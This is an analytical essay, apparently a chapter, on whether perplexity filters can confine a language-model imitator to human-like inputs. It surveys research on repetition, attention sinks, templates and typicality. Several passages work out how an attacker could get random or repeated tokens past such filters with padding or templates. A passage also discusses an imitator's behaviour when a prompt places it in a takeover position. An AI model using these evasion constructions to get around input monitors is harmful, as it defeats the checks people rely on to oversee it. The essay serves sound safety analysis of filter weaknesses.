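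In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) examined whether a single mechanism is responsible. They gave three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences. The models always continued with the most probable token (greedy decoding), and 82 per cent of the continuations fell into a loop. They compared these loops with ones they started on purpose by supplying the looping phrase twice. In both conditions, the probability of the next token in the loop rose with each cycle, but it started much lower when they supplied the phrase. Two attention heads in the 1.4-billion-parameter model were active in both conditions, while others mattered in only one. In the deliberate loops, some heads worked against the repetition, and more did so with each cycle. Switching off one component is therefore unlikely to remove the effect.

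The 82 per cent figure raises another problem for the repaired argument. People wrote those 16,000 openings, so a filter should accept them, but the repetition arose in the model's output, which the filter never checks. Greedy decoding produces more loops than random sampling, so the figure would be lower for a system that samples.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested ways to steer language models towards topics such as yoga. Strong interventions made the output repetitive, in one case little more than the word "yoga" again and again. The researchers scored the outputs with Llama 3.1 8B, both by perplexity and by asking the model to rate coherence. The coherence ratings correlated well with human ratings (0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the text), but perplexity did not line up with coherence. The researchers suspected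 that repetitive text was the cause, because a model that has seen one token 20 times will assign a high probability to another 20 repeats, and they set the perplexity results aside.

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently. But Yan and colleagues found that the effect grew with model size, so there is little reason to expect scale alone to remove it from a purely predictive model.

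### The arithmetic of a repeated sentence

Suppose a 20-token sentence has a surprisal of 4 nats per token the first time it appears and 0.05 nats per token in each repeat. The first copy has a total surprisal of 80 nats, and each further copy adds only 1 nat.

| Copies | Tokens | Total surprisal in nats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 40 | 81 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 100 | 84 | 2.3 |
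| 10 | 200 | 89 | 1.56 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 129 | 1.14 |

A filter with a perplexity threshold of 12 rejects this sentence when someone sends it once but accepts it when they paste it in twice. With fifty copies, the perplexity is close to its minimum.

Suppose a model's loss is 2 nats per token on the first repeat of a passage and halves with each further repeat until it reaches 0.125, after which it is 0.05 on every repeat. The filter then accepts the text from the third copy on, and fifty copies have a perplexity of 1.22. If the model instead gives each repeated token a probability of only 0.5, a loss of 0.69 nats, fifty copies have a perplexity of 2.1. These numbers are invented, and a real model takes longer to pick up the pattern.

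The content of the repeated sentence hardly matters. A uniform guess among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, so random tokens might average 15 nats each on their first appearance, or 300 nats for a 20-token sequence. If the repeats again average 0.05 nats per token, the perplexity of fifty copies is 1.42. A thousand tokens of repeated gibberish would therefore have far lower perplexity than ordinary English of the same length.

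### Whether repeated input changes behaviour

A low perplexity score on repeated text matters mainly because some models stop behaving as a person would, at least when the repeated unit is a single token. They first repeat the word as instructed, then switch to unrelated text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this failure to the way a transformer handles the first token of its input.

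In many models, later tokens give much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink, and it seems to help the model write fluently. Yona and colleagues worked out the mechanism in most detail for LLaMA-2. The heads in its first layer mainly attend to tokens different from the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which marks it as first. One or two neurons in an early layer then detect this and add very large values to the token's internal representation, which attract attention in later layers.

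This method fails on a long run of identical tokens, because each token in the run attends only to copies of itself. Yona and colleagues prove that as the run gets longer, the representation of its last token converges to the representation of that token on its own, so earlier text, such as an instruction, has less and less influence. The repeated tokens began to act as attention sinks after about 450 repeats in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in a Mistral model and 4,000 in Llama 3. Disabling the neurons sharply reduced the abnormal values, which is good evidence that the neurons cause them.

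When prompted with one word repeated over and over, Pythia-12b produced an explanation of 3D printing that closely resembles a web page in its public training data. The explanation is harmless and human in style, but a person who had been repeating one word would be unlikely to go on to explain 3D printing, so the response probably falls outside the human behavioural bound. Premise 1 of the repaired argument doesn't rule this out, because it covers only inputs from P.

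Some tokens never produce the effect in LLaMA-2, however often they repeat, and Yona and colleagues do not know how attention sinks lead a model to reproduce its training data. Long runs of one token may also have higher perplexity than repeated sentences. Once the model assigns the token a lower probability, each further copy adds more surprisal, so a perplexity filter might catch some of the runs that disrupt the model.

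Yona and colleagues warn that a rule against long runs of one token would not fix the cause, because they found inputs without exact repetition that activate the same neurons. They instead change the model so that the neuron responsible keeps its normal value for every token after the first. In three models, this change moved scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two percentage points.

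### Templates

A template keeps some words fixed and changes others, as a form or a product listing does. Yan and colleagues tested a minimal version with the LLaMA models. They built 20 lines of random tokens, keeping the tokens at a few positions the same in every line and drawing new ones for the rest. Even a single fixed token became more probable as the lines went on. When two fixed tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about zero to 0.4 within several lines. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the size of the gap made little difference. The effect was stronger with more fixed tokens and with a larger model.

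A template can get a lot of nonsense past a perplexity threshold because its predictable tokens lower the average loss. For example, a 20-token line might have 16 fixed tokens with a loss of 0.1 nats each, once the model has learned the pattern, and four slots filled with random tokens at 10.8 nats each. The total loss is 44.8 nats, or 2.24 per token, which gives a perplexity of about 9.4. A filter with a threshold of 12 would accept the line even though a fifth of its tokens are random.

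Templates affect what the model writes as well as how it scores the input. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B worked examples of multiple-choice questions, then masked the questions and the text of the options, leaving only the letters, the word "Answer:" and the final answers. The model remained just as likely to respond with one of the four letters. It became much less likely to do so when the researchers replaced the option letters and the answer marker with equivalents. The format of the examples determined the form of the answer, almost regardless of their content.

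Continuing a repeated pattern is usually helpful, since it is part of how a model learns a task from a few examples, but it can also mislead the model. In a test of whether sentences were positive, the examples repeatedly followed "Answer:" with "True", and LLaMA-65B then gave "True" for a sentence about falling revenue. The predictable template had overridden the one word that determined the correct answer. A person filling in a long form might make the same mistake, so this does not break the human behavioural bound.

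HTML tags, the codes that mark up headings and links on a web page, are another template. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines their effect on the perplexity of crawler tarpits, websites that feed automated crawlers large numbers of generated pages. Some of the text comes from a Markov process, which picks each word based only on the previous few, so the text soon stops making sense. With the tags left in, the pages still had low perplexity. When the researchers removed the tags, the median perplexity of every tarpit collection roughly doubled and rose above the filter's cutoff.

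Pipelines that prepare training data remove HTML before they apply any quality filter, and every pipeline in the study then discarded almost all of the tarpit text. An input filter can also remove HTML, but to remove other templates it would need to recognise every kind. Plain text can also be too predictable. Poison Fountain, one source in the study, serves text without tags, yet its text was more predictable to GPT-2-large and Pythia-1.4B than FineWeb, a large dataset of ordinary web text.

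### What lies at the low end of a web corpus

Several projects that selected training data by perplexity kept the most predictable documents and discarded only those with high perplexity, on the theory that the latter contain unnatural language. *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the documents with the lowest perplexity make the best training data.

They scored 7.6 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, using reference models of 124 million to 52 billion parameters. They then trained new models on the part of the data with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, keeping between 10 and 70 per cent each time, and measured how well each new model predicted other pages from the same archive.

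The models trained on the lowest-perplexity text generally did worst. Text of mid-range perplexity gave the best results, and a model trained on half the data, taken from that range, predicted the test pages about one per cent better than a model trained on everything. When a larger reference model was used to select the text, the models trained on the lowest-perplexity part did even worse. These results suggest that low perplexity does not identify the text most like the rest of the corpus. If it did, a model trained on that text should have predicted the corpus well, and a better reference model should have improved the selection.

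The result concerns usefulness for training, though, and human text can be useless for training. Marion and colleagues print nine samples from across the ranking by their largest reference model, and three are website terms of use. Two of those three contain the same phrase about the ownership of "User Submissions". One would expect text like this at the low end, because a model trained on many copies of a clause can predict it almost word for word, and a new model would learn very little from it.

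Marion and colleagues had already removed repetitive documents, so crude repetition probably accounts for little of the result. It can show up in ordinary data when nobody removes it. *Brevity is the soul of wit* (2024) measures the perplexity of code files of different lengths, cut into pieces of 4,096 tokens. Perplexity fell as files got longer, because the model had more context, then rose for files too long to fit in one piece, and fell again for the longest files. The researchers link this second fall to the repetitiveness they saw when they read the longest files.

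*Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models* (2024) reports a similar benefit from removing predictable text. Its method discards the samples with the least estimated information and beats random pruning by a wide margin. With up to 60 per cent of the data removed, the models predicted a separate test corpus better than a model trained on all the data. The researchers suggest this may be because the discarded samples tended to be redundant, but they did not test this directly.

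### The objection that the model scores this text correctly

Someone could argue that accepting repeated or templated text is correct if the text is in the corpus. Web corpora contain terms of use, product templates and pages that repeat themselves. The model gives such text a high probability because it was trained on a lot of it, as an accurate model should.

I mostly agree that boilerplate lies within the human text distribution, setting aside whether everything in a web corpus comes from a human demonstrator. Lawyers write terms of use and other people paste them into websites, so the training data contain many examples of what follows such clauses. The imitator has therefore been trained on similar inputs, and a filter should let these clauses through.

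The reply is weaker for repetition. People sometimes write one line a hundred times, for instance as a school punishment. But no corpus contains the random strings that Xu and Yan and their colleagues made up, and the models still gave those strings a high probability after enough copies. The models had learned from human text a general rule about copying, and they applied it to text no human had written.

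Training data still affect how strongly the rule applies. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) divided each of five datasets into six parts according to how many word pairs the documents repeated, then trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, which supports the objection, but the models also amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so even a model with perfect probabilities could get stuck in a loop. The amplification would be strong evidence of wrong probabilities if the output had been sampled at random.

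So the probabilities might be right. This would not rescue the filter, because perplexity would be low even if the scorer were P itself. Take the figure from Wikitext-103 and suppose that a human writer who has just finished a sentence repeats it 0.02 per cent of the time. Suppose also that people never get into a habit of repeating, so that the chance stays at one in 5,000 after every copy. Each repeat then costs 8.5 nats, all of it at the point where the writer starts the sentence again, and the rest of the copy costs nothing. Fifty copies cost 80 nats for the first and about 417 for the other 49, which makes 497 nats over 1,000 tokens:

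perplexity = exp(497 / 1,000) ≈ 1.64

In this example, P fully reflects how reluctant people are to repeat themselves. That reluctance adds 8.5 nats once every 20 tokens, and the average spreads it over all 20. A perplexity threshold of 12 allows 2,485 nats for a text of this length, about five times the repeated text's total. The filter therefore accepts a text that people practically never write, even though the probabilities are correct.

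It is also hard to argue that training makes the score correct, because models that predict human text about equally well can disagree about repeated text. Xu and colleagues showed this while trying to stop models from getting stuck in loops. They continued training their model on a mixture of normal text and artificial examples, each consisting of one sentence repeated until it filled the input. On the artificial examples, the loss pushed each token's probability down by a fixed factor from one copy to the next. The new model repeated itself much less, and its perplexity on human text was no worse. If the factor were one half, each copy's negative log-probability would be 0.69 nats per token higher than the previous copy's, and the repeated sentence in the table would fail the filter at any number of copies.

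A developer could use a model like this as the scorer, and it would probably handle repeated sentences. But someone had to identify repeated sentences as a problem and build examples of them, and a template with changing slots or a page full of tags might need its own examples. That work makes the filter much less simple, and the modified scorer would also reject the pupil's hundred lines, which a person wrote.

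## Typicality and why the most probable text is unrepresentative

Fifty copies of one sentence pass a perplexity filter because the filter has only an upper limit. A developer could add a lower limit to also reject text that is too predictable. Information theory gives some support for this fix, because nearly everything a random source produces has surprisal close to the source's average, and the single most probable output hardly ever appears.

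### A biased coin

If a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, since heads is the more likely result on every toss. The probability of that sequence is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so someone who repeated the 100 tosses many times would see it about once in 38,000 attempts.

Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable than that. But some 1.7 × 10¹³ different sequences have exactly 90 heads, and together they have a probability of about 0.13:

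1.73 × 10¹³ × 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.13

| Heads | Number of sequences | Probability of each | Probability of all together | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.00003 | 1.11 |
| 96 | 3.9 million | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.016 | 1.21 |
| 90 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.13 | 1.38 |
| 84 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.019 | 1.58 |
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10 |

For 100 flips of a coin biased toward heads, a filter that accepted low perplexity would rank 100 heads above every other sequence. MacKay's textbook chapter *The Source Coding Theorem* (2003) prints fifteen random samples from this distribution. Each contains between 7 and 16 tails, so none comes close to the most probable sequence.

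### The typical set

The entropy H of one toss is its average surprisal, which for this coin is 0.325 nats. The typical set contains every sequence x of length n whose own average surprisal lies within a small tolerance ε of H:

|−(1/n) ln P(x) − H| ≤ ε

With ε = 0.14, the typical set for 100 tosses consists of the sequences with 84 to 96 heads. Only about one in 770 billion of the possible sequences is in this set, but together they have 97 per cent of the probability. The all-heads sequence averages 0.105 nats per toss, which is too low for it to be in the set.

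The asymptotic equipartition property is the theorem that, for independent draws from one distribution, the probability of the typical set approaches 1 as n grows, however small the tolerance. It is the law of large numbers applied to surprisal. If we toss the coin 1,000 times and keep the same tolerance, the chance that the sequence falls outside the typical set is below one in a hundred million.

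Typical sequences have similar average surprisals, but their probabilities can differ widely. A sequence with 96 heads is about 280 billion times as probable as one with 84, and both are typical. MacKay therefore warns against taking the name "equipartition" to mean that typical sequences are all equally probable.

The smallest set that holds most of the probability differs from the typical set. It would start with 100 heads and add sequences in decreasing order of probability. The typical set leaves out the most probable sequences but loses almost no total probability, because there are so few of them. An atypical sequence can therefore still come from the source. Someone who sees 100 heads in a row suspects a two-headed coin because it would explain the result far better, even though the biased coin could also have produced it.

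Text is harder to analyze than coin flips because each token depends on the ones before it. The theorem extends to sources that are stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that their statistics don't change over time and that every long sample shows the same averages. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, point out that most neural language models are neither, so a typical set in the strict sense may not exist for them. They use typicality as an analogy, which is enough to suggest a test.

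### The most probable text under a language model

In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne searched for a machine translation model's most probable translation of each sentence in a set of English sentences, and found that it was the empty string for 51.8 per cent of them. The same year, Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed that GPT-2 produces degenerate text under beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial texts at each step. Random sampling from the same models gives less probable text that reads better.

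In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) repeated the exact search for the most probable text with larger models. The search is feasible because adding a token can never raise a text's probability, so the program can abandon any partial text that is already less probable than the most probable complete text found so far. For LLaMA-7B, a model trained only to predict text, the most probable response was empty for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 instructions. This fell to 16 per cent for a version trained further on instructions and 7.7 per cent for one trained further on conversations. When LLaMA's most probable response wasn't empty, it often repeated the prompt.

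Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfect model would rank a bad output first, so this behavior need not come from flaws in the model. Suppose people could write 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and errors in the data occasionally replace a good abstract with one of ten bad outputs. Each good abstract then has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so one of the bad outputs is the most probable text unless the errors are rarer than about one in 10²⁹. If the errors occur once in a trillion examples, a perfect model has to rank a bad output first, even though sampling from it would produce one only once in a trillion draws.

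Their measurements fit this account. The translation model's most probable output was empty more often for longer source sentences, even though the probability of the empty output fell with length. The number of acceptable translations grows so quickly with length that the probability of each one falls faster than that of the empty output.

Yoshida and colleagues note that the problem also occurs with outputs of normal length, even though perplexity divides by length, which seems to remove the advantage of short outputs. Suppose that once in a billion times, a translation model copies its input instead of translating it, and that once it starts copying, it gives every later token probability 1. The copy's total surprisal is 20.7 nats, however long it is. A 100-token copy therefore has a perplexity of 1.23, which is lower than that of almost any real translation of the same length.

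The most probable text can also be unrepresentative by being too good. In another of their examples, people write 100-word stories and misspell each word with a probability of one in ten. The most probable story has no misspellings, while an average one has ten. The chance of a clean story is 0.9¹⁰⁰, the same as the chance of all heads. (The paper gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance of misspelling every word.)

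But high-probability text can be well written, at least when it is short. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the output length at values up to 12 tokens, the most probable translations and story endings were nearly always fluent, provided the length left room for a complete sentence. Twelve tokens is too short to show most of the failures that worry a filter's designer, and the search takes too much compute to run at realistic lengths.

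Meister and colleagues tested the link between surprisal and quality more directly. They proposed that text seems human when its total surprisal is close to the entropy of the distribution, and unnatural when it is much higher or lower. They generated stories with GPT-2 and news summaries with another model, using several methods, and had five people rate each text. Human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the model's entropy. The worst-rated texts mostly had much lower surprisal, which makes a perplexity filter more likely to accept them. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher average ratings than texts outside that range.

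These results cover only English and models that are small by current standards, but more recent work finds the same pattern. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) plots a model's entropy as the model continues the words "The cat". The entropy stays within a middle band for a reference text, falls sharply when the output becomes repetitive, and rises when it becomes gibberish. The paper's method weights each candidate token by how uncertain its continuations are likely to be. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting stories and summaries to those from the usual sampling methods.

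This evidence supports a lower limit on perplexity, but it doesn't establish that text with mid-range perplexity is human. Ratings of this kind show that many bad texts have unusual surprisal. To rely on a filter, we need to know how many bad texts have ordinary surprisal.

### A test with two limits

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the idea into a test for images. They wanted to explain an earlier result. Researchers had trained Glow, a model that can compute the likelihood of an image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection than to its own training images, yet its samples never looked like house numbers.

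A bell curve in many dimensions shows how this could happen. Its density is highest at the centre, but the region near the centre has so little volume that almost no samples fall there. With d independent dimensions, nearly all samples lie about √d standard deviations from the centre. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so under such a distribution samples would lie about 55 standard deviations from the most probable image. Nalisnick and colleagues conjectured that images of house numbers lie in a region like this, where likelihood is high but samples from the model rarely fall.

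Their test checks whether a batch of M images has ordinary surprisal for the model:

1. Average the surprisal of the training images under the model, as an estimate of the model's entropy.
2. Take images from the same source that the model did not train on. Draw 50 batches of M images from them, with replacement, and record how far each batch's average surprisal is from the estimate.
3. Use the 99th percentile of those distances as the threshold.
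4. Compute the average surprisal of the new batch, and flag the batch if it is further from the estimate than the threshold, in either direction.

The test needs no examples of foreign images, and by design it wrongly flags about one per cent of familiar batches. The table shows the share of foreign batches it flagged. PixelCNN is another image model. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and NotMNIST contains letters in various typefaces.

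| Model and training images | Foreign images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the first row, a filter that accepted high likelihood would have accepted the house numbers more readily than the animals. The two-sided test improves on this by catching every batch of ten.

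But an input filter checks one input at a time. Averaging over a batch cancels much of the variation between individual images, so the average of ten familiar images stays close to the estimate and even a modest shift is detectable. A single image may differ from the estimate by more than the two collections differ from each other. The test caught only 42 per cent of pairs of house-number images, and it would presumably catch fewer single ones.

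A long text is a batch of tokens, and averaging over 1,000 of them cancels much of the variation from token to token. It doesn't cancel the variation between texts, because a poem is more surprising than a lease throughout its length. Suppose human texts average 2.5 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between texts. To accept 99 per cent of them, a filter needs a band from about 1.2 to 3.8 nats, or a perplexity of 3.3 to 45. For batches of ten texts by different writers, the band would shrink to between 2.1 and 2.9 nats. The developer could test inputs in such batches, but one bad input among nine ordinary ones would hardly move the average.

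The lower limit catches crude repetition. The 20-token sentence from the earlier example has a surprisal of 4 nats per token on first appearance and 0.05 in repeats. An input with four or more copies of it now fails because the average surprisal is too low. A single copy also fails, because 4 nats per token is too high, but two or three copies still pass.

The lower limit removes relatively few texts, however. By the counting argument given earlier, at most about 10⁵² texts of 100 tokens can average less than 1.2 nats per token, whereas the upper bound for texts below 3.8 nats is about 10¹⁶⁵. These bounds are not actual counts, but they suggest that most of the texts a generous upper threshold could admit are less predictable than those the lower limit removes. The extremely predictable texts are conspicuous because each one has such a high probability.

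The test also depends on how the entropy at the centre of the band is estimated. Nalisnick and colleagues first tried estimating it from the model's own samples, which is closer to the definition of the model's typical set, but this worked worse than using the training images. With Glow trained on clothing, the test flagged every batch of 25 letter images when it used training images for the estimate, and none when it used samples.

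The same choice arises for text, and a small training error doesn't make it harmless. Ahmed and Singh cite a bound on the gap between Q's entropy and the average surprisal of human text under Q:

|H(P, Q) − H(Q)| ≤ √(2ε(n + 1)) × (n ln V + ln(1/ε))

Here n is the number of tokens, V is the vocabulary size, and ε is the KL divergence per token. With n = 1,000, V = 50,000 and ε = 0.0001 nats, the bound allows a gap of about 4.8 nats per token, which is nearly twice the human average in these examples.

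Actual gaps are much smaller and can be in either direction. Cao and colleagues measured rising surprisal in the output of purely predictive models, which puts Q's entropy above the surprisal of human text. They also found that training models to follow instructions lowers the entropy, leaving it too low in the largest models. A band around Q's average could therefore be too high or too low for human writing, depending on the model, so a developer should set it using held-out human text.

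### What one average leaves out

Typicality depends only on a sequence's probability. Ninety heads followed by ten tails is as probable as any other sequence of 100 flips with 90 heads, so it is typical of the biased coin, even though the order would make an observer suspect that the coin had been switched after the 90th flip.

The same thing happens with text. Suppose each token in the first half of a passage has a surprisal of 0.1 nats and each token in the second half has 4.9. The average is 2.5, the same as the human average in the example, and the perplexity is 12.2. The first half might be one sentence repeated over and over, and the second half close to word salad. The passage passes as a whole, although the first half would fall below the lower limit and the second half above the upper limit if they were scored separately.

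An attacker can exploit this. If random tokens average 15 nats each, the figure used earlier, and repeated padding averages 0.05, a 1,000-token input with 164 random tokens and 836 padding tokens averages 2.5 nats per token. The repetition that the lower limit was meant to catch offsets the high surprisal of the random tokens.

The best defense is a windowed test, which computes the average over, say, every block of 50 tokens and rejects the input if any block falls outside the band. This catches both constructions just described, as long as the predictable and surprising parts come in long stretches.

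The drawback of testing windows is that short averages vary more. Suppose the surprisal of single tokens varies independently within a human text, with a standard deviation of 2.5 nats. The average of a 50-token window then has a standard deviation of about 0.61 nats, including the differences between texts. A 1,000-token text has 20 such windows, and all of them have to pass. To be sure of rejecting no more than one per cent of human texts, the developer can let each window of human text fail at most once in 2,000 times, which widens the band to roughly 0.4 to 4.6 nats. This band still narrowly excludes windows that average 0.1 or 4.9 nats.

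An attacker can also mix the easy and hard tokens more finely. The template from the previous section had lines of 20 tokens, 16 of them fixed and four random. Once the model has learned the pattern, each line averages 2.24 nats per token. Any window of 50 tokens averages between about 1.8 and 2.7 nats per token, wherever the window starts and wherever the random tokens fall in the line. If the fixed tokens are ordinary English, the first window passes too, so every window passes even though a fifth of the input is random.

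The developer could then compare the spread of token surprisals with the spread in human text. This would expose the template, since people don't normally make every fifth word random. The developer could also check other statistics, such as how one token's surprisal relates to the next token's. Each added check makes an attack harder, but the developer is no longer relying on typicality in the theorem's sense, which concerns only the average surprisal, and has to anticipate which feature of the surprisals will reveal the next attack.

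Nalisnick and colleagues found a failure of this kind without any attacker. They trained Glow on the celebrity faces in CelebA and tested it on CIFAR, whose photographs include animals and vehicles. The likelihoods of the faces and of the CIFAR images peaked at nearly the same value. The average surprisal of the CIFAR set was closer to the model's estimated entropy than that of unseen faces, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images and keep the faces.

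Larger batches don't help when two collections have the same average, because they only make the estimate of each average more precise. The PixelCNN model in the table had this problem with letters, which it flagged one per cent of the time at every batch size, no more often than it would be expected to flag clothing. Other models detected the same letters easily, so whether the test works depends on the model as well as the data. A developer can't tell in advance which foreign inputs will have a matching average.

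The test's default makes this worse for a safety filter. The test treats an input as familiar unless there is strong evidence otherwise, so an input that provides no evidence either way passes. Nalisnick and colleagues say that a safety-critical application should instead treat inputs as unfamiliar by default, which would require other datasets to compare against. Premise 2 of the repaired argument needs this stricter test, because it is the claim that the filter accepts only inputs from P.

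### Text sampled from the model

Even a perfect test of typicality under Q would only test resemblance to Q. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, by Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), makes this precise by proving an equipartition property for language models without assuming that the text is stationary or that its tokens are independent.

They replace the fixed entropy H with a quantity that depends on the text. At each position, the entropy of Q's probabilities for the next token is the expected surprisal of that token under Q. Averaging these entropies over the text gives the text's expected surprisal. When Q generates the text by sampling, the difference between actual and expected surprisal at each token has mean zero, whatever tokens came before. These differences tend to cancel, so over a long text the average actual surprisal converges to the average expected surprisal. Texts for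 which the two averages are close form Q's typical set.

Long text sampled from Q therefore almost always falls in Q's typical set, whatever its quality. Mudireddy and colleagues checked this with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, generating texts of up to about 10,000 tokens. In the runs they show, the actual surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of the expected value. They note that the theorem holds even for very long outputs, which can be ungrammatical, repetitive and generally poor.

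They then used Llama to score text from other sources. An article from *Harper's Magazine* was several standard deviations too surprising, and so was a text by ChatGPT. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were too predictable, because Llama had memorised them. For the *Alice* excerpt, the expected surprisal was 0.11 bits per token, or about 0.08 nats. Although a person wrote that excerpt and the model trained on it, the two-sided band would also reject it, because its average surprisal is far below 1.2 nats.

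These results come from only a handful of texts, and the scoring method may exaggerate the result for the magazine article. To save computation, Mudireddy and colleagues kept only Llama's 100 most probable tokens at each position. When the writer's actual token was not among them, they replaced the least probable of the 100 with it. Dropping the rest of the vocabulary lowers the expected surprisal, but the writer's rare words still count in full towards the actual surprisal. The article might have been closer to typical if all the tokens had been included.

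The moving target also makes the test more lenient in one respect than a fixed band. If a loop has gone on long enough for Q to give each repeated token a probability of 0.999, text sampled from Q would continue the loop for another 950 tokens about 39 per cent of the time. The continuation is then typical of Q in that context, although a fixed band around the human average would reject it.

Text that resembles Q can still differ from human text, even though Q learned from people, as the drift in the long samples that Cao and colleagues measured shows. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) makes a similar point about generation. Plain random sampling already draws from a model's typical set, at least for generators with no end-of-text token, but it has a reputation for producing poor text because the model differs from the true distribution of language.

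Mudireddy and colleagues did not prove the converse of their theorem, that a text in Q's typical set must have come from Q, and the balanced texts described above suggest that the converse is false. They still propose using the comparison to detect machine-written text. In their example, a detector attributes a text to the model if its surprisal is no more than three standard deviations above the expected value. On the texts they tested, an input filter that accepted only text typical of Llama would accept Llama's own output and reject the magazine article.

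## What it means for an input to belong to the human distribution

A filter that accepts Llama's own output and rejects a magazine article seems to misjudge which text is human, but "human" could mean several things. According to Premise 2 of the repaired argument, the filter accepts only inputs drawn from P. "Drawn from P" describes how a text was produced, but the filter has access only to the text. A developer therefore has to replace the phrase with a property of the text itself, and there are at least four candidates.

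### Four senses of membership

In the weakest sense, a text belongs to the human distribution P if it is in P's support, meaning that P gives it a probability above zero. A human demonstrator could have written any such text. This excludes almost nothing, because people can type random keystrokes, copy out a line fifty times or paste in the output of a program.

Density is a stricter criterion because it requires that people write such text often enough. It has to apply to kinds of text, such as complaints to a landlord, because even an ordinary 100-token text has a probability of around one in 10¹⁰⁸ in its exact wording. The result therefore depends on how broadly someone defines each kind. Nearly all English passes if "English prose" counts as one kind, while sufficiently narrow definitions make every text the only example of its kind.

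A text has human origin if a person wrote it, but the text itself may not show whether one did. "Thanks, see you on Monday" is the same string whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a study of 71 snapshots of the Common Crawl archive, leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text because the distinction between human and AI writing isn't meaningful for them. A text of human origin can also be far from ordinary, such as a bizarre string that an attacker types by hand.

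The training data cover a text if they contain enough similar text for the imitator to have learned how people continue it. Coverage depends on P, on the sample the developers happened to collect, and on how the network generalises from that sample.

| Input | Could a person write it? | Do people often write such text? | Did a person write it? | Do the data cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thank-you email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
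| The same email from a chatbot | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A poem in a language rarely found online | Yes | No | Yes | Barely |
| Random keystrokes from an attacker | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Two unrelated passages that a program joined | Yes | No | Only the parts | Only the parts |

Premise 1, that the imitator behaves as some human might in the same context, depends on coverage because the imitator learns how humans behave only from its training data. Density and human origin help indirectly, by making coverage more likely. A training sample contains mostly what people write often, and if the people who send inputs resemble the demonstrators, most of their inputs will be of kinds found in that sample. But human origin is neither necessary for premise 1, as the chatbot's email shows, nor sufficient, as the attacker's keystrokes show.

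Coverage is hardest to get in some of the situations that matter most for safety. Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on no human ever having gained total control over humanity, which means no record shows what a person did from that position. A prompt that describes it in plain English could still have low perplexity. People have written plenty of fiction about it, so the data cover how an author continues such a story, but not how someone who actually held that power would act. Cohen and Hutter can reply that an imitator would already have stopped imitating anyone by the time it gained such control. That is reasonable for real events, but it doesn't tell us what the imitator does when a prompt convincingly but falsely places it in that position.

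### Demonstrators and the web corpus

Cohen and Hutter assume a dataset in which each record shows what word a human wrote next. But a language model's corpus comes largely from the web and includes some machine-written text.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), about 10 per cent of the pages in the July 2026 sample had signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of those published since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The share was about 10 per cent on .com sites and about 1 per cent on .edu and .gov sites. The company Graphite got a higher figure by counting only articles and listicles, by publication date. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that about half of new articles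 have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025, with little change. Pew's figures are uncertain because they depend on signs in the text, and it is difficult to tell from text alone whether a person or an AI wrote it.

A model trained on this corpus learns a mixture of P and whatever distribution the machines write from. The mixture can be mostly human overall and mostly machine in a particular context. Suppose machines wrote 10 per cent of the pages, and a certain opening line appears on one machine-written page in 1,000 but only one human page in 100,000. The machine share of pages with that opening is then

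(0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.00001) ≈ 92 per cent

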